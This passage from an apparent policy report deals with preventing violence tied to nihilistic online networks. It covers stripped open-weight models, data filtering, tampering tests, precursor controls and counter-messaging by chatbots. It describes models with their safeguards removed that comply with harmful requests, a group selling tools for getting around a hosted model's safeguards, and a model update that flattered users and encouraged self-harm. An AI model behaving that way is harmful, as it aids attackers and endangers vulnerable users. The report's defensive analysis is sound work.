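Arrests do the most damage where a few people supply something that others can't easily replace. Terrorgram's core members wrote and designed its magazines, work that takes skill and time. In 764, by contrast, people compete for the leadership. Argentino reports that the arrest of two prominent members in 2025 left a gap, and that a third man, who had served a three-year sentence in Romania, soon began to fill it and claimed ownership of the current 764. One of the two arrested men also returned, after Greece's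 supreme court refused to extradite him to the United States.

A change of leader may even cause a burst of abuse. Com groups sometimes announce a week in which members should commit as many offences as possible, online and offline. Argentino says people use these campaigns when they take over or revive a group. Police about to arrest a leader could therefore warn platforms to expect successors who want to prove themselves.

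An arrest doesn't take a manual out of circulation either. *Escape The Void* (Sivignon, 2026) reports that the leader of MMC was arrested in 2024, yet the student who attacked a school in Nashville in January 2025 named him in his manifesto as an inspiration. But imitators don't always find an audience. In November 2025, a new Com group published a nine-page guide to killing, mostly recycled from older ones, and it drew little interest. These few cases suggest, but don't prove, that a talented propagandist is harder to replace than a chat administrator.

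Supporters could also turn a prisoner into a martyr. Terrorgram's followers call admired attackers "Saints", a title they have given mainly to people who killed, so they may not give it to a jailed editor. A more immediate problem is that Humber allegedly communicated with attackers from jail, which prisons can restrict.

### Preparing an attack alone, with or without AI

Some terrorism offences don't require a group. The UK's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to prepare in any way for a terrorist act that one intends to commit. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers collecting, possessing or viewing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. One British 764 member was sentenced to six years for possessing a terrorism manual, encouraging suicide and possessing indecent images of a child. Mehra and Hartgers note that most countries don't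 punish the mere possession of terrorist material.

The preparation offence may not cover a TCC fan who plans a school shooting for fame, because British law defines terrorism partly by its political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Canada and Australia also require a motive of this kind, while the Dutch test is whether someone intended to spread fear. After the Southport murders, some people wanted the British definition to include violence without such a cause. Hall opposed this because it could expose people to terrorism charges for sharing or praising material that is now lawful. An offence of preparing a mass killing for any reason would fill this gap while criminalising less speech.

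Section 58 makes no distinction between human and machine authors, so bomb-making instructions from a chatbot should count the same way as a downloaded manual. Viewing them may be enough, even if the user saves nothing. It is less clear how a court would treat instructions that can't work, since a defendant could argue that they are of no use to a terrorist. If the chatbot refused, the user would have no instructions to possess, but the question might still help to prove that he was preparing an attack.

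These offences are harder to apply to propaganda. Althorpe was convicted because of what his videos and images encouraged people to do, and he would presumably have been convicted even if AI had generated them. But many of these networks' pictures don't call for violence. ISD also doubted whether British authorities would pursue unbranded Terrorgram material, and image generators make it even harder to show that a picture came from a particular network. If a chatbot itself praises an attack in a private conversation, there may be no human author with the necessary intent.

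The EU's rules on terrorist content depend on what the material does rather than on a list of groups. Authorities can order a hosting service to remove such content within an hour, and the service must keep a copy for six months. The rules cover material that a service spreads to the public, so they don't cover instructions that someone generates and keeps on a laptop. Police will usually find those instructions only if they seize the laptop for another reason.

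### Blurred boundaries, exploited teenagers and notoriety

Governments disagree about who belongs to which network. In August 2024, a man stabbed people outside a mosque in Eskişehir, Turkey. New Zealand cites him in its case for listing Terrorgram, and Canada cites him in its case for listing MMC. Argentino also places him in the TCC. The man told investigators that he disliked people and wanted to create a sensation.

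Canada's participation offence partly addresses this concern because it depends on what someone did to strengthen a group and why. A teenager who reposts a 764 picture for attention shouldn't meet that test. The British membership offence gives less protection to people on the edge of a network. Rebranding creates the opposite problem, since members can drop the name 764 and carry on. New Zealand listed the Order of Nine Angles, an older neo-Nazi and satanic network, and described 764 and MMC as linked to it. Argentino welcomes this as a way to cover several networks at once, but a broader listing makes it harder for people to know whether they are breaking the law.

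The treatment of teenagers is a stronger reason for caution. Sivignon describes young people who move between being victims and perpetrators. A 14-year-old who has hurt someone on a blackmailer's orders may be even less willing to ask for help if that means admitting to terrorism. In Sweden, two children below the age of criminal responsibility faced court proceedings over stabbings linked to 764 and No Lives Matter. Mehra and Hartgers warn that lowering that age could lead recruiters to target even younger children.

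Some offenders are adults, however. *Distinctive Hallmarks* (Nocte, 2026) examined 42 people arrested between 2021 and 2025 and found an average age of 25, though the sample may underrepresent minors because courts often keep their names and cases private. Prosecutors could reserve terrorism charges for organizers and treat coerced children mainly as victims, while still protecting the people those children might hurt.

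Listing could also give 764 the notoriety its members want. Mehra thinks a terrorist label might increase the network's perceived importance. This is plausible in a subculture that ranks people by how much they shock others, but it is an inference from members' motives, and nobody has shown that Canada's listing attracted recruits. A record prison sentence can also confer status, and few people would stop prosecuting child abusers for that reason. Officials can at least avoid ranking offenders, since some members would probably take the description in the headline of ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years* (2026) as a compliment.

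## Restricting the distribution of models, apps and materials

Prosecutors need a suspect, but a shop that refuses to sell a chemical, or a website that stops offering a model, can hinder people the police have never heard of, whatever their cause. These restrictions also hinder everyone else, and the people turned away can often find another supplier.

Restrictions on distributing models, apps and materials work best at a chokepoint. Whether something is a good chokepoint depends on how many of the people the restriction targets rely on it, how easily they could replace it, and how much lawful use the restriction would prevent. For example, nearly every attacker relies on the electricity grid and would struggle to replace it, but cutting off a town's power to stop one attacker would prevent too much lawful use.

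### Who supplies stripped models

A company can withdraw a hosted model but not an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show the difference. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

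The two stripped models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, which complied with almost every harmful request, are a tiny sample of what people can download. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a report by the company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original stripped models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had turned these into 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers. After a new tool made stripping much easier in November 2025, new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The counts are rough because an AI model sorted the entries and nobody measured its accuracy. Most of the demand has little to do with terrorism. Of the 1,643 apps they found that use stripped models, the largest group were general chatbots, and they classed a quarter as plainly malicious, built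 for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware.

Many scattered hobbyists make stripped models, and 61 percent of them published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the copies. Removing those accounts from Hugging Face would have only a limited effect. Even if nobody took their place, about 3,960 copies and all the originals would remain, or 64 percent of the total. Removal would also block a lot of lawful use, since only 364 of one account's more than 26,000 models are stripped copies. Another of the three disappeared from the site after the researchers collected their data. They write that its 936 copies persist elsewhere, but not how many they could still find.

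Making stripped models less convenient to get may work better. Forty-three percent of the apps mention a registry that lets users add a model with a single command, while 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new apps began to climb in mid-2025 as that registry matured, months before the surge in stripped models. The timing doesn't prove that the registry caused the growth, but it is consistent with what happened to banned communities, which lost their casual users most easily. If the registry stopped listing stripped models, a curious 15-year-old might give up, though a specialist would be delayed by only a few minutes.

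### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, requires uploaders to minimise the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". A model altered to refuse nothing would seem to break this rule. Yet *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on the site, and Hugging Face had labelled only 16.5 percent of them as not for all audiences.

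*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 stripped models in July 2026. In early October, the site took down one whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up other stripped models by the same uploader and models by other people that were also advertised for hacking, and did not answer questions about why it treated them differently. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed for breaking into computer systems. The developer of a stripping tool replies that an altered model is just "an answering machine" with no particular purpose.

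He has a point about purpose, so it makes a poor basis for a rule. An uploader can change the description and keep the model. Hugging Face could instead test what its most popular models do, and restrict those that give serious help with mass violence. It would have to grade how serious the help is, because many models with their safeguards intact would fail a simpler test. In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism reported that 60 percent of more than 130 AI systems had failed its assessments (Kitson, 2026, *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*).

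Hosting platforms could check users' identities before letting them download a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) counts such checks among the main controls that remain once a developer has published a model. A university researcher can easily pass one, while someone planning an attack may not want their name linked to a model stripped of its safeguards. They could still look for a copy elsewhere. To find out how often that happens, a host would have to search other sites for the models it has restricted. Ordinary hashes miss compressed copies because these are new files. Researchers can sometimes infer from a copy's parameters which model it descends from, but people who put in some effort can defeat this method too.

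### Testing a model as an attacker would alter it

A developer can't correct a model after releasing it openly, so it has to test the model first. Ordinary tests measure how often the model refuses requests, which reveals little about a version that someone has altered to stop refusing. In a tampering test, the developer's own staff alter the model as a hostile user might and then measure what it can do.

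The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Under the framework, developers need to run tampering tests before releasing a model openly, and should compare the results with what people can already get from existing tools and models. If the tampered model adds too much to that, the developer can postpone the release, limit access to vetted users, or offer the model as a hosted service.

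Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tried it first, then a wider group got access through Z.AI's servers, and finally the company published the parameters. This probably gave defenders some time to prepare, but the safeguards didn't last. The model that Hugging Face removed in October was a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker also reports that Anthropic, a competitor, removed the model's restrictions and found that it then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

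The framework does not fully cover misuse by self-directed attackers. Its red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, mass persuasion and loss of control over AI. A model that was excellent at planning a school shooting might cross none of them. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category, which would close the gap with little extra work, since the testers have to alter the model anyway.

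### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. A more durable safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on many home computers. They tried to keep the training data free of biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless by itself. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents for removal, and in one variant a small classifier rechecked some of them first. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The strictest version removed about 8 percent of the documents from the main phase of training, many of them presumably harmless.

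The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on the targeted biology. To simulate an attack, the team then trained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of words). The filtered models were still substantially resistant, whereas safeguards that developers add after training have generally failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many, because anyone who can manage a hundred can probably manage thousands. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. Even the harmless stand-in collection they used, with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

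Later research suggests that filtering can be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to be dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. On medical text, that model did no better than an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the models that worry governments are hundreds of times larger.

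Developers dislike filtering partly because scientists need the sensitive knowledge it removes. A company that wanted one model with that knowledge and one without it would normally have to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to keep the knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer can remove. This achieves a result close to that of filtering with only one training run. A company could then give verified chemists the full model and publish the reduced one.

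Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and note that developers publish too little about their filters for precise comparisons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. They point out that the model adds less in that case because a user could read the search results directly, although it might still explain what the user doesn't understand.

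Filtering has a more basic limit against the attacks that self-directed users actually carry out. The biology of dangerous viruses is a specialized field with its own vocabulary, but the chemistry of homemade explosives overlaps with what schools teach, and neither research team tested filtering it. No filter can remove a model's ability to draw up a timetable or describe a building. Filtering also doesn't seem to change a model's manner, such as its toxicity or eagerness to comply. It may therefore protect well against the rarest and worst attacks, but it will do very little to prevent a stabbing or the creation of a propaganda picture.

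### The case for open models

Open models have large benefits that anyone who wants to restrict them has to weigh. Tse and colleagues mention that outsiders can check a developer's claims, that people can run the model on site when sensitive data must stay there, and that speakers of less common languages can adapt it without waiting for a large company. Open models also keep a few firms and countries from owning the technology. Safety research benefits too, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them. A small charity that moderates extremist posts could train an open model to recognize them, without sending the posts to a company whose chatbot might refuse to process them.

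But a mistaken release cannot be undone. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to 12 months, so an ability that companies keep behind classifiers this year may be in a downloadable model next year. Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of the models and information people already have. Withholding a model inconveniences lawful users and hardly affects attackers if ten similar models are already in circulation, but it may save lives if the model would be the first open one that could coach a beginner through building a working bomb. This supports strict tests for the few most capable releases and light rules for the rest. But every new model can look like a small step from the last,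 and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. Developers should therefore also compare a new model with what was available two or three years earlier.

Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism doesn't want a ban on open models either. He considers it proportionate to intervene "at the distribution and evaluation layers", and his organization wants governments to track how models stripped of their safeguards spread. Tracking seems the right place to start, because without it a government can't tell whether removing a model reduced the supply or just moved it elsewhere.

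### Payment companies, app stores and nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. They have few lawful uses and little public support, and many depend on paying customers. That makes them about the easiest target for distribution limits. If the limits work badly against these apps, they will probably work worse against extremist tools, which people often give away.

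Payment companies can change how a website behaves, because a business that relies on card payments can't easily do without them. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. But according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai users organized on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. They had started as soon as Civitai hinted at a change, and the company then gave uploaders a short period before it removed anything. As with Kiwi Farms, the warning gave people time to prepare. Fewer people may have used the models after the move, but the number of uploads doesn't measure use.

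People don't need a specialized app. In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3 percent of tools had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

Apple and Google control how most people install apps on their phones, and each can remove an app from its store for everyone at once. But the seller can then offer the same service as a website or as a bot inside a messaging app. Garcia and colleagues found 110 projects that connect stripped models to Telegram. Removed apps still lose their place in the store's search results and recommendations, so fewer people should come across them by chance.

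The European Union has gone further and banned nudification apps. The ban is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026), and it began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Under the scope that negotiators agreed in May, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market in order to create such images, or without reasonable measures to prevent them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Rules also apply to deployers, which in EU law means those who use a system other than for private, non-professional purposes. The duty to take reasonable measures matters most, because it can apply to general image tools that are not marketed for creating nude images.

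A day after the ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is much too soon to call the ban a failure, but the sites evidently don't go offline by themselves, so regulators will have to act against the operators or the companies that serve them. To measure the ban's effect, someone should compare visits from EU countries in the months before and after it began to apply, and do the same for a country without a ban. The count should include sites that open under new names, because a regulator that tracked only the ten best-known sites might mistake a move to a new address for a closure.

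Lawmakers could create a similar duty to take reasonable measures against instructions for mass violence. It would be harder to enforce, because most people can recognize a fake nude, but judging whether an attack plan would work can take a bomb squad commander. If the law didn't specify how dangerous an answer must be for the duty to apply, cautious companies would also refuse history students' questions.

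### When server companies can stop an extremist chatbot

Some AI tools are made for extremists from the start. Neves describes one that its makers promoted on nihilistic Telegram channels as a way to uncover someone's private details in seconds. Its website looks like any other software company's, with price tiers and a login page. But an earlier version of the site listed the administrator of a Com channel that engaged in sextortion as a contact. A hosting company that checked only the current site would find nothing wrong, so it depends on researchers who follow the channels to tell it what the tool is for.

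Whether anyone can then stop a tool like this depends on how it runs.

| How the chatbot runs | Who can stop it | How easily the operator can recover |
|---|---|---|
| On another company's hosted model | The company that hosts the model | With difficulty, if other hosts refuse too |
| As a large stripped model on rented servers | The server company | By finding another firm with suitable chips |
| As a small stripped model on the operator's own computer | Network and web-address providers, in part | Often within days |
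| As a file that each user downloads | Nobody, once people have it | There is nothing to recover |

The first row includes a criminal group that used exposed login details to get into Microsoft's hosted OpenAI service, then sold that access together with tools for getting around the safeguards. The group's business depended entirely on this service, which made Microsoft a chokepoint. In the second row, large models are harder to move than an ordinary website because they need expensive chips. But Garcia and colleagues found that 41 percent of the entries in their data were models with three to eight billion parameters, the range easiest to run on laptops and home graphics cards.

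Network providers can also block a site's address within a country. This stops people who won't look for a way around it, though a careless block can cut off harmless sites too.

Protecting lawful speech also limits which tools companies can reasonably restrict. Gab's chatbot Arya endorses conspiracy theories but argues against violence. "Freemanbot" offers legal advice to sovereign citizens, who typically believe that the law doesn't bind them. Both may do harm, but a server company that dropped them would be judging opinions, which it is badly placed to do. It has much better grounds to drop a tool that helps people find and blackmail victims.

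Firms that openly sell uncensored chatbots are easier to influence. Garcia and colleagues describe one that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it alongside mainstream ones. Such a firm has customers, suppliers and a reputation, so a payment or server company could probably persuade it to add safeguards against violence. It would be too late to contain the model itself, because volunteers have already made 73 copies.

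### Explosives, firearms and synthetic DNA

Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a bomb still has to obtain the ingredients. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, argues that AI leaves the physical obstacles to chemical and biological attacks in place but moves early research into private conversations, where the authorities can't easily see it. If so, purchases of materials become a more valuable warning, since they may be the first sign anyone else can notice.

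Ricin plots illustrate how hard it is to turn instructions into a weapon. Alexe cites more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the preparations were generally crude and impure. In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat uncovered a plot in which a doctor had allegedly turned his flat into a laboratory, under the direction of a handler from Islamic State's Khorasan branch. He had used search engines and at least one chatbot to research ingredients and possible suppliers. He had not managed to isolate the poison, even though he had medical training and a handler, which a self-directed user would usually lack.

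The EU controls the chemicals that people use to make explosives, known as precursors, under Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021. Sellers may not supply certain chemicals to the general public above set concentrations, although member states can license individuals to buy them. Anyone may buy a second group of chemicals, but shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions involving either group to national authorities within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual amount or combination, or won't show identification.

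These controls do well on all three questions about chokepoints. Most people who want to build a bomb need some of these chemicals, the substitutes are often worse or harder to handle, and professionals can still buy what they need. A seller's report also has an advantage over one from an AI company, because it concerns something a person has done or tried to do in the physical world, while a chat may be fiction or a bad joke.

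It is much harder to show how many attacks the rules have prevented. The preamble to the 2019 regulation credits the previous rules, from 2013, with helping to reduce the threat, but this is the lawmakers' own judgment, not a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The number of suspicious-purchase reports doesn't measure prevention, for the same reason that OpenAI's 200 referrals don't. Police could learn more by tracing where the ingredients of seized bombs and failed bombs came from, and whether another seller had refused the buyer first. Shop staff need better training if most ingredients came from ordinary shops that reported nothing, while border controls are the weak point if most came from abroad.

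Reports also fail when nobody follows them up. Months before Anders Breivik's attacks in 2011, Norwegian customs gave the security service a list of people who had bought chemicals from a Polish company. Breivik was on it, but the service did not investigate him in time. He had also registered a farm business, which made his fertilizer order look normal. Exemptions for professionals are necessary, but they need their own checks.

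Gun laws work in a similar way, at least where buyers need a licence. EU rules generally require a good reason for owning a firearm and exclude people who are likely to be a danger to themselves or others. In the United States, where guns are easier to buy, many young attackers don't buy one. *Protecting America's Schools* (US Secret Service, 2019) found that about three quarters of the school attackers who used firearms had got them from the home of a parent or close relative. Locking up guns at home may therefore protect schools better than checking buyers at the shop, and parents can do it without knowing anything about the True Crime Community. Printing gun parts at home weakens both measures.

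Synthetic DNA involves far fewer people but could do much greater harm. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and many of them check each order against known dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Alexe describes transcripts that scientists gave to the New York Times, in which chatbots explained how to buy raw DNA and assemble it into harmful pathogens. Even if such advice is accurate, a careful supplier can still refuse the order. Genuine laboratories can identify themselves easily, so screening burdens them little. But screening has long been largely voluntary, and a buyer needs to find only one supplier that doesn't do it.

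These restrictions don't help against attacks with kitchen knives or cars. Every household has knives and most have a car, and no government could ration them because of a few attackers. Controls on explosives usually still save lives when they push someone towards a knife, since most people can do less damage with one. But switching weapons doesn't always reduce the harm. A man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016. Cities can put barriers around crowded places, but the best chance of stopping someone who intends to stab his classmates is that a person close to him notices and knows where to get help.

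## Counter-messaging and referral to support

Counter-messaging is any communication intended to weaken the appeal of violence or lead people towards help. It is meant to change what people want, whereas most other measures stop them from getting something, such as an answer, an audience or a chemical. It doesn't require knowing who belongs to a network. But researchers have mostly studied its effect on attitudes, beliefs or clicks, which are much easier to measure, and have rarely tested whether it reduces violence.

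### Whom each method can reach

The term covers five methods, which reach different people at different moments.

| Method | Whom it can reach | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-narratives (stories or videos that undercut propaganda) | Anyone who comes across them, mostly people who aren't extremists | People who distrust the sender |
| Inoculation (warning people in advance about manipulation) | People who haven't met the propaganda yet, such as school classes | People who are already convinced |
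| Counter-speech (replies to hateful posts) | People who post hatred in public, and onlookers | Silent readers and closed chats |
| The Redirect Method (advertisements shown to people searching for extremist material) | People who search for it | People who get it from friends or recommendations |
| One-to-one conversation | Anyone willing to talk | People who hide their plans |

Counter-speech is limited as a way to prevent attacks because replies to hateful posts mostly reach frequent posters, and on Stormfront the violent users posted less than the non-violent ones. Search advertisements can also reach people who never post.

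### Counter-narratives

*Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies from 2000 to 2018, mostly of university and high school students. In the 11 randomized trials it pooled, people who saw a counter-narrative scored 0.38 standard deviations lower on risk factors such as hostility towards another group (uncertainty range 0.23 to 0.52). With an effect of that size, the average person who saw the counter-narrative is less hostile than about 65 percent of those who didn't. Seven weaker studies, which compared the same people before and after, found almost no change.

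Few of these studies dealt with terrorist propaganda. One told participants about Poles who had helped Jews during the Second World War, and others showed Muslims helping their neighbours. In one trial, film clips of helpful Muslim characters made participants much more willing to live near Muslims or rent a room to one, but sharply raised their scores for social stigma. One stigma question was whether most people would think less of a Muslim, so participants may have become more aware of other people's prejudice rather than more prejudiced. Still, the clips would have seemed helpful or harmful depending on which outcome the trial measured.

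The reviewers most wanted to know whether counter-narratives reduce the intention to act violently. Only three studies came close to measuring this, and none found an effect. One measured support for American military action in Muslim countries and the other two measured agreement with extremist statements, not what participants themselves would do. The review is therefore hardly evidence that counter-narratives fail to prevent violence, because nobody had really tested that.

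### Inoculation

Inoculation is named after vaccination. A teacher or video warns people that somebody will try to manipulate them, shows them a weak version of the argument or trick, and explains what is wrong with it. The review by Carthy and colleagues included only one randomized inoculation study, which tested the method against anti-government conspiracy propaganda. The effect was 0.57 standard deviations, larger than the review's average.

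In *Vaccinating Against Hate*, a later experiment that ISD cites, the communication scholar Kurt Braddock gave 357 people far-left or far-right propaganda to read, after warning some of them about it. Those he had warned found the extremist group less credible. The warning also made them resent the attempt to persuade them, and that resentment lowered their intention to support the group. Games such as *Bad News* teach the same lesson by having players build a fake-news empire and use the tricks themselves.

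According to ISD, nobody had tried inoculation against nihilistic networks by early 2026. It should suit 764 well, because a child who has learned how its members move from friendly chat to blackmail may recognize the pattern before sending a picture. It suits the TCC much less, since most fans seek out material about killers on their own, without being tricked. A lesson about the fandom could also introduce it to pupils who had never heard of it, so schools would do better to teach pupils to recognize extortion tactics than to teach them the names of attackers.

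### Replies to hateful posts

The best trial of counter-speech took place on Twitter. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (2021), Hangartner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,350 users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to four groups. One group received a reply asking them to think about how the people they had insulted would feel. Another received a joke, a third received a reminder that anyone could see their post, and the fourth received no reply.

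Over the next four weeks, users who received the empathetic reply posted about 0.1 standard deviations fewer xenophobic messages than users who received no reply, and they deleted more of their old ones. Jokes and reminders had no consistent effect.

An effect of 0.1 is very small, but it is more convincing than most in this field because the study counted what real users posted, not what they said about themselves, and they didn't know they were being studied. A single short reply also costs almost nothing. But the fact that users posted fewer insults is only weak evidence that they became less likely to attack someone.

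### Advertisements for people who search for propaganda

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed the Redirect Method with Moonshot and others in the mid-2010s. People who searched for Islamic State slogans saw an advertisement next to the results. It led to a playlist of existing videos, for example by defectors or by clerics who rejected the group. The videos didn't look like government messages, which would have put off the intended viewers.

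Helmus and Klein examined an American version in the RAND report *Assessing Outcomes of Online Campaigns Countering Violent Extremism* (2018). They found that people clicked on the advertisements about as often as on ordinary ones, but they couldn't tell how the videos affected viewers.

An advertisement can get many more clicks than the number of people it persuades. Suppose 100,000 searches bring up the advertisement, 3 percent of people click on it, and a tenth of those watch a video to the end. The campaign can report 3,000 clicks, but only 300 people watched the whole video. Some of them will be students or journalists, others will be supporters looking for something to mock, and even a sympathetic viewer may not change their mind. The organizers could learn more by withholding the advertisement from a random half of the searches and comparing what people in each half search for later.

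The method also depends on people using search engines. Someone who asks a chatbot about Islamic State sees no playlist unless the chatbot's maker adds one. But unlike an advertisement, the chatbot can respond to the reasons the person gives.

### Chatbots that argue with conspiracy theories

In trials published in 2024, the psychologists Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. Belief fell substantially and remained lower two months later. This surprised many researchers, who had assumed that such beliefs hardly respond to evidence.

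To find out why it worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with a total of 2,193 American adults, removing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants named a theory, explained why they believed it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| What the chatbot did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
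| **First experiment** | |
| Argued with evidence, as in the original trials | 10.9 |
| Informed participants without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Argued in what participants were told was a debate | 11.9 |
| Argued after participants were told that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
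| Argued with evidence, as in the original trials | 14.6 |
| Sent one tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. The first experiment could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about six or seven points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In the second experiment, among participants who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23 percent leaned against it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5 percent after a conversation about something else. Most believers therefore still believed their theory after the standard conversation, though usually less firmly.

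The effect doesn't seem to depend on awe of computers. In a 2025 study that Costello and colleagues cite, belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell less among people who distrusted AI, but still by more than ten points.

It is less clear how far such results carry over to other attitudes. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American adults talk to a chatbot whose opinions sometimes didn't fit its party. The mismatch was meant to soften hostility between the parties, but most of the effects had disappeared a month later. The difference may arise because people remember a fact about a particular theory, while daily news and conversation keep renewing their feelings about their opponents. If so, a chatbot may do more lasting good by correcting a false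 claim about migrants than by trying to make someone like them.

### Whether the volunteers resemble people close to violence

The participants in the 2026 experiments were paid volunteers from an online panel. Their average age was 36 in one experiment and 41 in the other, and more than half had a degree. They signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, so it didn't attract only people who enjoy having their views tested. But the participants did not include teenagers who were planning to attack their classmates.

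Even among people who considered the theory very important to how they saw the world, the conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points more than the unrelated chat did. The difference was 7.3 points among those whose friends and family mostly shared the belief. People who had already heard counterarguments and found them weak were harder to persuade. This suggests that committed extremists may be harder to persuade too, since they have usually heard many counterarguments.

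A bigger problem is that changing someone's beliefs may not prevent violence. Many of the theories were about subjects such as the moon landing or aliens, and even among people with radical political views, fewer than 1 percent ever act on them violently. Someone preparing an attack may want revenge or fame, and losing an argument about facts would not satisfy either desire. Unlike the volunteers, who were paid, he also has no reason to sit through the conversation.

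*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tests the method on theories about a political assassination. Its second experiment began with 2,249 American adults. Participants rated their beliefs and also how justified they thought people on their own side were in using violence, threatening opposing leaders or frightening opponents online. These added ratings are a much better measure than belief in a theory, although approving of violence by others is different from planning it.

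Among extremist beliefs, the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with migrants, is probably the most promising target for these conversations. The Christchurch attacker named his manifesto after it. The theory includes factual claims about birth rates, migration and who decides policy, which a chatbot can answer one by one. A sensible next trial would recruit people who believe the theory and think it justifies violence, and follow them for longer than two months.

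### Why arguments about ideology miss nihilistic networks

Evidence can refute only claims, and a TCC fan who finds a killer beautiful or feels that nobody else understands him hasn't made one. Neither has a 764 member who hurts an animal to impress a chat room. ISD points out that private chats in these networks contain very little ideological discussion, and that members add slogans to their violence afterwards to make it look as if it served a cause. Rebutting those slogans would not address the members' reasons for the violence.

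Another approach is to ask a fan to think about the victims. The chatbot did roughly this when Costello and colleagues told it not to use evidence. In 91 percent of those conversations, its first message asked participants to consider the people affected, such as the victims and rescuers of the 11 September attacks, and belief fell by less than four points. On Twitter, however, empathy was the only approach that worked. The two results are compatible, because thinking about a victim is no reason to doubt a theory but may be a reason to stop insulting people. Admiring a killer seems closer to insulting people than to believing a theory, but nobody has tested whether empathy reduces it, and some fans already say they pity the victims.

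A clumsy campaign may also do harm. ISD warns that cynicism and dark humour are central to these communities, and that members would probably turn an official video into a joke, giving them more material to share.

### Peers, moderators and adults who can help

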